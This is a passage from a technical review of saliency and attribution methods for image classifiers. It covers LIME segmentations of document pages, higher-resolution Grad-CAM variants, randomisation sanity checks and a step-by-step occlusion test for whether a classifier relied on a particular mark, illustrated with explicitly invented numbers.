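The text boxes were the same in all five combinations, so the loss of stability came from dividing the background, which gave LIME more weights to estimate from the same copies. The correlation also counts every region equally, so low agreement doesn't show that the top of the ranking was unstable. Agreement falls when hundreds of blank cells with weights close to zero swap places between runs, even if the most important text box always comes first.

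Tan and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't fit here, because this surrogate had no ridge penalty, so the number of regions is the more likely cause.

Finer cells brought only a limited gain in faithfulness. The deletion score improved from 0.133 with the 4×4 grid to 0.084 with the 10×10 grid, then stopped improving. The insertion score fell throughout, from 0.522 with the 4×4 grid to 0.266 with the finest. R² rose slightly between the 10×10 and 30×10 grids, but this may be overfitting. With 300 regions and 1,000 copies, a linear model fitted and scored on the same copies would have an R² of about 0.30 even if the class probabilities were random. Overfitting could also explain why quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC despite being much less stable.

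The very coarse regions of the plain 4×4 grid were the most stable of all nine segmentations, but their deletion score of 0.126 was worse than that of either superpixel algorithm. (The paper's discussion gives this score as 0.389, but its results table has 0.126.) Telnoff and colleagues suggest that such large cells mix the evidence with uninformative background. Repeated runs can select the same cell without showing which part of it mattered.

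The 1×1 grid, the extreme case, had the highest R² in the table (0.571) but by far the worst deletion score. Painting the entire background black changes the page so drastically that this one region may account for much of the variation in the class probability. A linear model can then predict the probability fairly well without ranking the text correctly.

### Where the code ranked on 60 pages

Telnoff and colleagues then checked by hand where the code ranked on 60 pages. With text boxes alone, the code had the largest weight on 15 of them. With SLIC, it was among the five most important regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71.

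Someone who looked at LIME's usual picture of five SLIC superpixels would therefore have missed the code on ten of the 15 pages, and showing more superpixels would hardly have helped. On a page with 77 superpixels, a random ranking would put the code in 39th place on average, so SLIC may have given almost no indication on those ten pages that the code mattered. SLIC still did better than chance overall, because it ranked the code in the top five on five of the 15 pages, while a random ranking would do so on only about one.

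### How a superpixel loses a code

The paper illustrates the problem with two pages. On the first, the text-box version gave the code the largest weight, while SLIC highlighted the areas around it. Telnoff and colleagues attribute SLIC's failure to dilution, because the small code had merged with its background. On the second page, SLIC divided the code among several superpixels but still gave it considerable weight. They think the network relied so heavily on this code that it stood out even with SLIC.

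Merging the code with its surroundings in one superpixel lowers the code's weight only if hiding the surroundings has the opposite effect, which could happen because hidden regions are replaced with black. Suppose hiding the code lowers the probability of "invoice" by 0.10, but blacking out the surrounding margin raises it by 0.08. The superpixel's weight would then be only 0.02. A tight text box covers much less of the margin, so it adds less black to the page.

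Splitting a code across superpixels can reduce the weight even without such cancellation. A code 24 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image is wider than the spacing between SLIC's default 100 centres, so it will probably cross a superpixel border. If the network needs the entire code, each piece gets only a fraction of the weight, and ordinary text could rank above every piece.

The amount of the page that LIME hides at once may matter as much as the borders. SLIC blacks out about half of the page in a typical copy, while using text boxes alone blacks out only about half of the text. If the network can't recognise an invoice on a half-black page, showing or hiding the code will make little difference to the probability.

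Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *DocXplain*. They tested explanation methods on 4,000 RVL-CDIP pages by inverting small squares of each page, first from the most to the least important and then in the reverse order. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, and higher is better. For a ResNet-50, LIME with SLIC scored 8.88. Occlusion, which hides one 16×16-pixel square at a time, scored 37.31. Their own method, which hides words, lines, text blocks and pieces of background one at a time, scored 40.67.

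Occlusion ignores the layout of the text, yet it did almost as well as a method built around that layout, so badly placed borders can't fully explain LIME's low score. Hiding only a small area at a time probably helped both of the better methods. The test may also favour occlusion, because the test and occlusion both change small squares. To separate the two explanations, one could run LIME with SLIC again and paint hidden regions white instead of black, which would remove the text but leave the paper around it almost unchanged.

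### Can the 60 pages show that text boxes are better?

Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages by the text-box ranking, so the sample was not neutral. Suppose that text boxes and SLIC each ranked the code first on 15 of the 60 pages, but not on all the same ones. Whichever method was used to choose the pages would then look better than the other. A fair comparison would require either reporting how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed or choosing the pages without using either method.

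The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 37% for the 15 of 60 pages (25%), and about 15% to 58% for SLIC's five of 15.

Ranks also mean different things when the number of regions differs. Fifth place is in the top 25% of 20 text boxes, but in about the top 6% of 80 superpixels. With text boxes, empty space, table lines and logos outside the boxes can't receive any weight, even if the network relies on them, so the code could rank first because the strongest evidence on the page has no region.

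When Saifullah and colleagues left the background out of DocXplain, its score for a ResNet-50 fell from 40.67 to 30.45, which suggests that the background contains useful evidence. Invoices, budgets and forms may be especially affected, since their layout helps distinguish them from other documents.

Text boxes also depend on the recognition software. If it misses a code, the code has no region and LIME can't highlight it. Many codes are short, rotated or stamped over other content, and Larson and Leach expect recognition engines' readings to differ more for codes than for body text. On handwritten pages, two engines shared only 9% of the words they read. Saifullah and colleagues avoided text recognition for this reason and merged nearby dark pixels into words, lines and blocks.

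Even with these objections, SLIC's results are not reassuring. If a code influenced the network on even a few of the ten pages where SLIC ranked it so low, a low rank is poor evidence that a classifier ignores a code. We can conclude much less from the 60 pages about how often text boxes identify the right evidence.

### Erasing the codes

Larson and Leach tested classifiers' reliance on the codes without using an attribution map. They trained a detector to find the codes, painted them white on all 40,000 test pages, and measured the change in accuracy. White is a better replacement than black because a black bar hides the digits but still shows the code's position and length, both of which can help predict the category.

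Painting the codes white lowered the accuracy of Larson and Leach's ResNet-50 from 90.9% to 87.7%. Four general image models that had never been trained on RVL-CDIP became 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate, so the change did not seem to make the pages harder to classify. The ResNet-50 had therefore learned to use the codes. When retrained on pages without them, it reached 90.2%, so the rest of the page contained nearly enough evidence to replace the codes.

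The 3.2-point loss in accuracy is compatible with LIME ranking the code first on a quarter of the pages tested, because the two numbers measure different things. LIME can rank a code first even if the network would give the same answer without it. Accuracy changes only if the network switches to another class, and a page that becomes wrong can be offset by one that becomes right. LIME also estimates the code's effect on copies in which about half of the other text is hidden, so the code may matter more there than on the complete page.

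Erasing the codes lowered the accuracy of the seven image classifiers that Larson and Leach trained by 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages whose original label was doubtful or could not be corrected, and by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The doubtful pages make up only 9% of the test set, so they account for about a third of the total loss, and the other two thirds comes from ordinary pages. These figures support a weaker claim than Larson and Leach's conclusion that classifiers use the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the content of the page doesn't support.

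The loss varied widely between classifiers. With the codes erased, DocXClassifier, a network designed for documents, lost 0.9 points, while Donut, which reads text directly from the page image, lost 11.0 points. Telnoff and colleagues studied a single ResNet-50 on three of the 16 categories, so the code could rank first much more or less often for another classifier, even with the same text boxes.

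## Choosing a finer map, and judging whether it is more faithful

Many methods produce maps that look sharper than Grad-CAM's grid or LIME's superpixels. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* lists nine high-resolution methods related to Grad-CAM, and warns that a sharp map can still be unfaithful. Some methods get the added detail from the classifier, by using its earlier layers or its outputs for shifted copies of the image. Others get it from edges in the image or from a separate model that outlines objects, so a different classifier could produce almost the same fine detail.

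### Finer grids from earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM does badly there because it gives each feature map a single weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, give every cell its own weight instead. The weight is the cell's gradient if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ max(0, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j))

This is HiResCAM's formula without the negative gradients. Jiang and colleagues then combine maps from several layers, so that deep layers supply the rough location and earlier layers supply the detail.

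The detail comes from the classifier's own feature maps, but it is noisy because gradients in the early layers of a deep network can change erratically from one cell to the next. LayerCAM also leaves out evidence against the class. If one channel adds 3 to the class score in a cell and another subtracts 5, HiResCAM leaves the cell blank, while LayerCAM gives it a 3. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) instead keeps one weight per feature map and reduces the noise.

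Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, avoid gradients in the early layers altogether. Their method, FG-CAM, starts at the last convolutional layer and works backwards:

1. It multiplies each feature map by its Grad-CAM weight, which gives every cell in every channel an importance.
2. It divides each importance among the values in the previous layer that produced it.
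3. It repeats this until it reaches a layer with the desired grid, then adds up the channels and sets negative sums to zero.

For the second step, let xᵢ be a value in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ⁺ its connection to output j (or zero if the connection is negative), and Iⱼ the importance of that output. The value then receives

Iᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺ xᵢ / Σₘ wₘⱼ⁺ xₘ) × Iⱼ

Suppose an output with an importance of 6 has three inputs with values 2, 1 and 4 and connection weights 0.5, 1 and −0.3. The products are 1, 1 and −1.2. FG-CAM counts the negative product as 0 and divides the importance in proportion to the others, so the inputs receive 3, 3 and 0. The total is still 6, so FG-CAM distributes the coarse map's evidence over smaller cells without adding to it.

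Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, using blurred pixels as the replacement. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Grid | Grad-CAM insertion | Grad-CAM deletion | LayerCAM insertion | LayerCAM deletion | FG-CAM insertion | FG-CAM deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 0.439 | 0.154 | 0.566 | 0.100 | 0.602 | 0.096 |
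| 28×28 | 0.300 | 0.191 | 0.541 | 0.093 | 0.592 | 0.095 |
| 56×56 | 0.233 | 0.169 | 0.513 | 0.085 | 0.586 | 0.093 |

FG-CAM's scores barely change as the grid becomes finer, while Grad-CAM's insertion score falls by almost half. But Qiu and colleagues give no scores for Grad-CAM at the last layer, where people normally use it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a fine FG-CAM map is more faithful than a plain coarse one.

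Another version of FG-CAM removes weaker patterns before working backwards. On the 56×56 grid, this raised the share of the map inside the object's box from 51% to 65%, but the insertion score minus the deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, fell slightly from 0.494 to 0.486.

The class affects only FG-CAM's starting importances. After that, the method follows positive connections in the same way for every class. If "cat" and "dog" both depend on the same channel, FG-CAM divides that channel's importance in the same proportions for both. The fine detail therefore shows which early features activated the channel, but it may not show what distinguishes the two classes.

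### Combining two layers with SVD-Fusion CAM

*SVD-Fusion CAM* combines the deepest grid with a finer one from the middle of the network. For each layer, the method arranges the gradients in a matrix G with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, and HiResCAM keeps every number. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the strongest patterns, which it finds by singular value decomposition:

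G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term combines one pattern of positions, u, with one set of channel weights, v. The terms are ordered by strength, σ. The method keeps the first one to three terms, multiplies the result by the feature maps cell by cell, and adds up the channels. It then scales each layer's map to its own range, enlarges both maps and averages them.

The detail comes from the classifier, but the user chooses how much weight to give each layer. For brain scans, the researchers weighted the two layers equally. Because the method scales the maps before combining them, a bright spot from the finer layer doesn't show how much that layer's evidence contributed to the class score.

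They chose the layers and number of terms on separate images, then tested the method on 859 MRI slices with brain tumours and 1,401 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. In the table, lift is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the tumour, divided by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. The insertion and deletion scores come from 180 of the MRI slices.

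| Method | Lift, MRI | Hit rate, MRI | Hit rate, photographs | Insertion, MRI | Deletion, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 89.0% | 0.823 | 0.465 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 91.4% | 0.840 | 0.442 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 84.8% | 0.806 | 0.492 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, deepest layer only | 2.19 | 25.8% | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.453 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 94.7% | 0.847 | 0.510 |

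Adding the finer layer helped most with small targets. Pituitary tumours cover an average of 0.9 cells of the deepest, 8×8 grid. Their hit rate rose from 7.3% to 27.7%, compared with 1.3% for Grad-CAM. On photographs, the gain was 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. The paper recommends adding a finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells.

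By this rule, the 15 mm lung nodule discussed earlier needs a finer layer, because its box covers only 7% of a ResNet-50 cell. Even on a 28×28 grid, the box would cover only about 1.1 cells.

The finer grid alone doesn't explain the gain. Combining two layers using a single weight per channel lowered the hit rate on brain scans from 20.5% to 18.7%.

Better localisation also didn't always mean greater faithfulness. For the photographs, the researchers kept only the first term of the decomposition, which holds about a third of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). At the deepest layer, this concentrated the map on the object more than HiResCAM's full gradient did, with a lift of 1.72 against 1.63. But the map did slightly worse on both tests of faithfulness, insertion (0.838 against 0.854) and deletion (0.353 against 0.341).

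### Fine lines from input gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Guided Grad-CAM together with Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes Guided Grad-CAM as a hybrid of the two kinds of method.

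Guided backpropagation carries the gradient of the class score back to the pixels. At each layer that sets negative values to zero on the forward pass, it blocks the gradient for those values and also discards negative gradients. The resulting image shows fine detail, such as whiskers, eyes and stripes. Multiplying it by the Grad-CAM map removes most of the detail outside the highlighted area.

Guided backpropagation tends to highlight strong edges whether or not they mattered to the network's decision. A Guided Grad-CAM image of a cat may therefore show sharp whiskers and little else, and the whiskers can look like the evidence the network used even if they weren't.

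### The model-randomisation check

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a check for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from output to input, and recomputes the map. A network with a random output layer can no longer classify images, so a map that reflects its decisions should change.

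Grad-CAM passed a check in which researchers randomised the classifier's later layers to see whether the maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same. The lines in a Guided Grad-CAM picture are therefore poor evidence of what the classifier used.

The SVD-Fusion CAM researchers ran the check on 60 brain scans. They measured the absolute rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation and averaged the results over five sets of random weights. A lower number means the map changed more.

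| Method | Output layer randomised | All layers randomised back to a middle block |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.280 | 0.264 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 |

Eigen-CAM has to score 1.000 in the first column because it computes its map from the feature maps alone, and randomising the output layer doesn't change those.

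LayerCAM's high score probably comes from discarding negative gradients. With a random output layer, each cell has both positive and negative gradients. LayerCAM uses only the positive ones as weights, and over hundreds of channels the weighted sum of activations is roughly proportional to the cell's total activation. If most cells in the trained network also have mixed gradients, its map will look much like the one from the random layer. In HiResCAM, positive and negative contributions can cancel, so the map depends more on the class.

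This weakens the case for LayerCAM based on its 30.7% hit rate on brain scans, the highest among the older methods. A tumour that stands out from the surrounding tissue may activate many filters even if the network barely uses them for its decision. However, the researchers ran LayerCAM only on the deepest layer, although it was designed to make earlier layers usable too, so the result doesn't show how well the finer maps from those layers would do.

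Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. A method can also pass even if its outlines come from a segmentation of the image rather than from the model, as LIME's do.

### Why deletion scores can penalise a fine map

On the brain scans, adding the finer layer worsened SVD-Fusion CAM's deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510, although its insertion score barely changed and its localisation improved. The researchers suggest that with a finely structured map, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less coherently than removing one solid patch.

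Suppose the test removes 1,024 pixels. With a coarse map, these might form a single 32×32 block, so everything in that block is lost. With a fine map, they might be scattered evenly over a 64×64 area, leaving three quarters of the pixels in each part of it. A filter that combines neighbouring pixels could still detect most of the pattern, so the class score might fall slowly even if the fine map had ranked the pixels correctly.

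Scattered deletion can also have the opposite effect, because it adds artificial edges. The solid block has 128 pixel edges bordering the rest of the image. If the 1,024 scattered pixels are in random positions, they have about 3,072. The extra edges may themselves lower the class score, making the fine map look more faithful than it is.

The results are mixed. In Qiu and colleagues' test, LayerCAM's deletion score improved as its grid became finer, but its insertion score got worse. On everyday photographs, adding the finer layer improved SVD-Fusion CAM's deletion score slightly, from 0.353 to 0.349. The SVD-Fusion CAM researchers argue that deletion is less reliable on MRI scans because removing tissue creates an image unlike anything in the training data, but they did not test this directly.

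One can compare a coarse map with a fine one more fairly by averaging both over the same 32×32 blocks and deleting whole blocks. This shows whether the fine map ranks the larger areas at least as well as the coarse one. One can test the detail inside the blocks by mirroring the fine map within each block and repeating the pixel-by-pixel deletion test. Mirroring keeps the texture about equally fine but moves the detail to the wrong place. If the score stays the same, the test provides no evidence that the original detail was correctly placed.

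### Several shifted copies of the image

Augmented Grad-CAM runs the classifier on shifted or rotated copies of the image and computes a coarse map for each. Shifting an image by eight pixels changes where its contents lie relative to ResNet-50's 32-pixel cells. The method then looks for one fine map that would reproduce all the coarse maps if it were shifted or rotated in the same ways and reduced to the coarse grid.

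Suppose a tiny mark activates only the cell that covers it. Shifting the image by 0, 8, 16 or 24 pixels horizontally and vertically gives 16 copies. Each copy's map locates the mark only to within a 32×32-pixel square, but when the shifts are reversed, all 16 squares overlap in one 8×8 area. This finer detail comes from the classifier, because it depends on how the network responds to each copy.

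Averaging the enlarged maps improves the position of the peak but not its sharpness. With every possible shift included, the average peaks at the mark, which removes an error of up to 22 pixels. But about 1,350 pixels are then above half the peak value, compared with 628 for a single map. Solving for a fine map can reverse some of this blurring but can also amplify small differences between copies. A smoothness setting limits this amplification but also affects how sharp the borders look.

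Real cells respond to much more than the pixels beneath them, so the gain is usually smaller than in this example. The classifier may respond differently to a rotated image. If the class score varies a lot between copies, their averaged map may not explain the original prediction. Computation also grows with the number of copies, because each needs its own forward and backward pass.

### Learned upsampling

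Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, replace bilinear upsampling with a small trained network that uses the original image as a guide. For each output pixel p, JAFAR computes a list of numbers called a query from the colours and textures around it. For each cell c, it computes a key from the image and the classifier's features at that position. The better a query matches a key, the more that cell contributes to the pixel:

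F̂(p) = Σ_c a(p, c) × F(c)

Here F(c) is the list of feature values in cell c, and F̂(p) is the upsampled list at pixel p. The weights a(p, c) are positive and add up to one for each pixel. Unlike the weights in bilinear upsampling, they depend on content as well as distance, so the features can change abruptly at the edge of an object.

Training JAFAR requires no labels. Couairon and colleagues shrink an image by a factor of two to four and compute its coarse features. They then train JAFAR to predict the finer features that the same network computes from the full-size image. This teaches JAFAR how features vary within an image, but not which of them affected a particular class score.

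If Grad-CAM's channel weights stay fixed, each pixel in the enlarged map is a weighted mean of the original cell values, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. An enlarged 14×14 map is therefore still computed from only 196 values, which JAFAR spreads along the contours of the image. If the classifier used only the left half of a uniform object that fits inside one cell, JAFAR could not show it.

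Couairon and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs using ViT-B/16. They kept only the pixels where the map was positive and measured the average drop in the class score. They also calculated a composite score that is higher when the drop is small, the highlighted area is small and the map stays similar when recomputed on the masked image. SAPA and FeatUp are two other learned upsampling methods.

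| Upsampling | Average drop (%) | Pixels highlighted (%) | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| SAPA | 8.5 | 69.6 | 55.4 |
| FeatUp | 15.3 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

JAFAR kept fewer pixels than bilinear upsampling and still had a smaller drop, which is some evidence that the parts of the image it removed were less useful. Most of its lead in the composite score comes from its smaller maps. If it had highlighted as many pixels as bilinear upsampling, with its other results unchanged, its composite score would have been about 62.5, almost the same as that of bilinear upsampling.

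The test also favours maps that follow object outlines, because a classifier can easily recognise a neatly cut-out dog even if it originally relied on only the dog's ear. The result therefore doesn't show that JAFAR's borders match those of the region the classifier relied on.

Producing a 224×224 map takes about 17 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, but each classifier needs its own trained upsampler.

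### Object outlines from a segmentation model

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) describes DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's superpixels with regions from Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained to outline objects. DSEG-LIME places a grid of 32×32 points over the image, and SAM outlines regions at those points. The method discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a hierarchy, with a car, for example, above its doors and windscreen.

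DSEG-LIME first runs LIME on the top level, assigning any leftover pixels to the nearest region. If the user wants more detail, it splits the most important regions into their parts and runs LIME again. Knab and colleagues show this with a photograph of a horse-zebra cross, which the classifier labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first level highlighted the whole animal, and the second highlighted patches with zebra-like patterns.

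The outlines come from SAM. As with superpixels, only the choice of regions to highlight reflects the classifier.

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs with EfficientNetB4 and 256 altered copies per image. They tuned the other segmentation algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions, and highlighted up to three regions per image. Incremental deletion hides regions in order of importance until the predicted class changes, and a lower score is better. In a separate study, 87 people rated explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for ordinary LIME.

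| Regions | Class unchanged with only the highlighted regions | Class changed after hiding them | Incremental deletion | Image highlighted | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 77 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 1.12 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.81 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 1.57 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 1.49 | 12% | 3.25 |
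| Compact watershed | 79 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 0.79 | 12% | 2.59 |

Hiding DSEG-LIME's regions changed the prediction far more often, partly because SAM can put a whole dog in one region, while hiding three SLIC regions may leave half of the dog visible. The result is good evidence that the prediction depended on something in the highlighted objects, but it doesn't show which part.

DSEG-LIME divided the images into an average of only 21 regions, about a third of the number that Garreau and Mardaoui found with LIME's defaults. Its regions have neater outlines than LIME's, but they are larger.

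DSEG-LIME did worse than SLIC on incremental deletion when used with ordinary LIME. With three other versions of LIME, its score improved to between 0.44 and 0.50, better than any other segmentation. It isn't clear why the LIME version mattered so much more for SAM's regions than for the others.

Much of the advantage disappeared when Knab and colleagues split the regions into parts. With ordinary LIME, keeping only the highlighted parts preserved the prediction for 63 images, compared with 74 for SLIC. Hiding those parts changed the prediction for 45 images, compared with 39 for SLIC. People's high ratings for DSEG-LIME aren't conclusive evidence of faithfulness either, because they judged how easy the explanations were to understand.

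The 500-pixel limit matters when the evidence is small. A 16×16-pixel mark covers only 256 pixels, so DSEG-LIME would discard its region and merge those pixels into a neighbouring one. Lowering the limit would help only if SAM outlines the mark. Knab and colleagues caution that DSEG-LIME may do worse than ordinary superpixels when finding meaningful regions requires specialist knowledge.

### Choosing between the methods

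The plain coarse map is Grad-CAM for the first six methods and LIME with ordinary superpixels for DSEG-LIME.

| Method | Source of the detail | Cost | Evidence on faithfulness | When to prefer the plain map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | Feature maps and positive gradients, often from earlier layers | About the same as Grad-CAM for one layer | At the deepest layer, it barely changed when the output layer was random | To compare classes |
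| FG-CAM | The coarse map, divided among earlier features | An extra pass back through the layers | Scores hold up on finer grids, with no comparison with last-layer Grad-CAM | To tell similar classes apart |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | Gradients and feature maps from two layers | 3% more time than Grad-CAM | Passes the randomisation check, with no clear gain over HiResCAM on insertion | For targets larger than about four cells |
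| Augmented Grad-CAM | The classifier's responses to shifted and rotated copies | One forward and backward pass per copy | Keeps any errors that Grad-CAM makes on every copy | If the class score varies between copies |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Mostly image edges | An extra backward pass | Fails the randomisation check | To find out what the classifier used |
| JAFAR | Image content and the classifier's features | Training for each classifier, then about 17 ms per map | Smaller drop than bilinear upsampling with fewer pixels, but borders remain untested | If readers might take the border as evidence |
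| DSEG-LIME | SAM's object outlines | About 1.8 times as long as LIME with SLIC | Hiding its regions changes more predictions, but the regions are large | For small marks, textures and unfamiliar kinds of image |

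## Testing a claim about particular pixels

A sharper map can suggest, but not confirm, which mark a classifier used. To test a claim such as "the model based its decision on this mark", one can change the mark's pixels and run the classifier again. A thorough test takes about a hundred runs, a tenth of the number LIME uses by default.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim as a set of pixels. Outline the mark on the image at the size the classifier receives, including the faint rim that resizing leaves around it. Don't adjust the outline after seeing a result.
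2. Hide only those pixels and record the class score, both raw and as a probability.
3. Hide control patches of the same size and shape, one at a time, elsewhere in the same Grad-CAM cell or LIME superpixel.
4. Show the mark alone, with everything else hidden, then do the same for each control patch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second replacement.
6. Shift the image by half a cell and recompute Grad-CAM, or segment it again with other settings and rerun LIME.

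The controls belong in the same cell or superpixel as the mark because the map can't distinguish between the pixels there. If hiding any other patch in the cell lowers the score as much as hiding the mark does, the result supports the claim that the model relies on the cell, but not that it relies on the mark in particular.

The raw score matters when the classifier is very confident, because a large change in the score may barely change the probability. With two classes, for example, a fall in the winning class's lead in raw score from 8 to 5 lowers its probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993.

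The two replacements should be of different kinds, because a replacement that leaves the evidence recognisable will not reveal its effect. A flat colour removes texture but adds an edge, while a blur adds no sharp edge but keeps some of the colour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that solid colours look unlike real tissue, that large masks can remove several features at once, and that small masks can amplify noise. Repeating the test on several images helps when the mark is only a few pixels wide.

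### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A ResNet-50 labels a 224×224-pixel photograph of a parcel "fragile" with probability 0.90. The parcel has a printed 8×8-pixel wine-glass symbol next to a strip of red tape. The Grad-CAM map has one hot cell, so 628 pixels are above half the maximum. LIME gives its largest weight to a superpixel of 1,490 pixels. The symbol lies in both areas but covers only 10% of the Grad-CAM patch and 4% of the superpixel.

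The tester hides 25 control patches, 15 in the rest of the cell and 10 in the part of the superpixel outside the cell. The table gives the probability of "fragile" for this parcel and for a variant in which the two maps look the same but the symbol is irrelevant.

| What the classifier receives | Symbol matters, flat colour | Symbol matters, blur | Symbol irrelevant, flat colour | Symbol irrelevant, blur |
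|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Symbol hidden | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One control patch hidden, average | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| One control patch hidden, lowest | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Rest of both highlighted areas hidden | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Only the symbol visible | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Only one control patch visible, highest | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

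In the first case, covering the symbol with a flat colour lowers the probability by 0.59, compared with an average of 0.02 for the controls. If the symbol were no different from the other 25 patches, it would have the largest effect only about 4% of the time. The symbol alone also produces a high probability, and covering the rest of the highlighted areas has little effect. The test narrows the evidence from well over a thousand pixels to 64, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the glass's bowl or its stem.

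In the variant, hiding the symbol has no more effect than hiding an average control patch. Hiding the rest of the highlighted areas lowers the probability to 0.27, but this removes far more of the image, so it needs its own control. If hiding an area of the same shape elsewhere on the parcel leaves the probability at 0.84, the evidence probably lies near the symbol, perhaps in the red tape.

The claim that the tape affects the score is then a new one, and is best tested on another photograph, because someone who keeps trying patches on the same image will eventually find one that lowers the score by chance.

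### When two marks each suffice

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) calls a minimal set of pixels sufficient if the classifier gives the original class when only those pixels are visible. A minimal set is necessary if hiding it changes the class. Hiding particular pixels therefore tests whether they are necessary, while showing them alone tests whether they are sufficient, and the results can differ.

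| Hiding the mark | Showing it alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Same class | The mark was enough, and nothing else could replace it |
| Score falls | Different class | The mark works only together with other evidence |
| Little change | Same class | Other evidence can replace the mark |
| Little change | Different class | The tests give no sign that the classifier used the mark |

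Suppose the parcel has two wine-glass symbols, and the classifier needs only one. In another invented example, the probability is 0.90 with both visible, 0.88 with only the left one, 0.89 with only the right one and 0.22 with neither. Testing each symbol separately would suggest that neither matters. The interaction between them is

I = f(both) − f(left only) − f(right only) + f(neither)

which gives 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.89 + 0.22 = −0.65. A strongly negative value means that the symbols can replace each other. If the classifier needed both, the four probabilities might be 0.90, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.21, and I would be +0.62. A value near zero means that their effects simply add up. Raw scores are better for this calculation, because a probability can't exceed 1 and two strong independent marks can therefore look interchangeable.

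If a mark is hidden and the map is recomputed on the altered image, the new map may highlight the mark's substitute, if it has one. Inpainting needs extra care because, as Lindl and colleagues point out, when an object spans two regions, the inpainting network may erase it only if both are missing.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tested whether different regions of an image could each support the same classification. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7×7 grid of patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept a VGG network's class probability at 90% or more of its original value. About 80% of the images had such a group of ten patches or fewer. The widest search found two or more non-overlapping groups in 18% of the images. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping groups per image, which is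 hard to reconcile with that percentage, so the true frequency is uncertain.

A search can also miss another sufficient set of pixels, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that deciding whether an image has another sufficient set is computationally hard in general.

Adding more pixels from the same photograph can even change the predicted class. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet-50 predicted "ladybug" from a small set of pixels, but adding at most 20 more changed the prediction to a young newt. A test that records only the predicted class can also miss a large drop in confidence. In another of their examples, a few pixels were enough to keep the class "washbasin", but with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph.

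### Shifting the image or changing the regions

Half a cell is 16 pixels for ResNet-50's last layer and 8 for ViT-B/16. The cleanest way to shift an image is to crop a slightly larger original at two positions, because padding with black would add an artificial edge.

Suppose a mark is centred on pixel column 100 and only the cell covering it responds. That cell spans columns 96 to 127, so the enlarged map peaks at column 111.5, which is 11.5 columns to the right of the mark. If the mark shifts 16 pixels to the right, to column 116, it is still in the same cell. The peak stays at 111.5, which is now 4.5 columns to the left of the mark. If the mark shifts 32 pixels instead, to column 132, the peak moves to 143.5 and is again 11.5 columns to the right of the mark.

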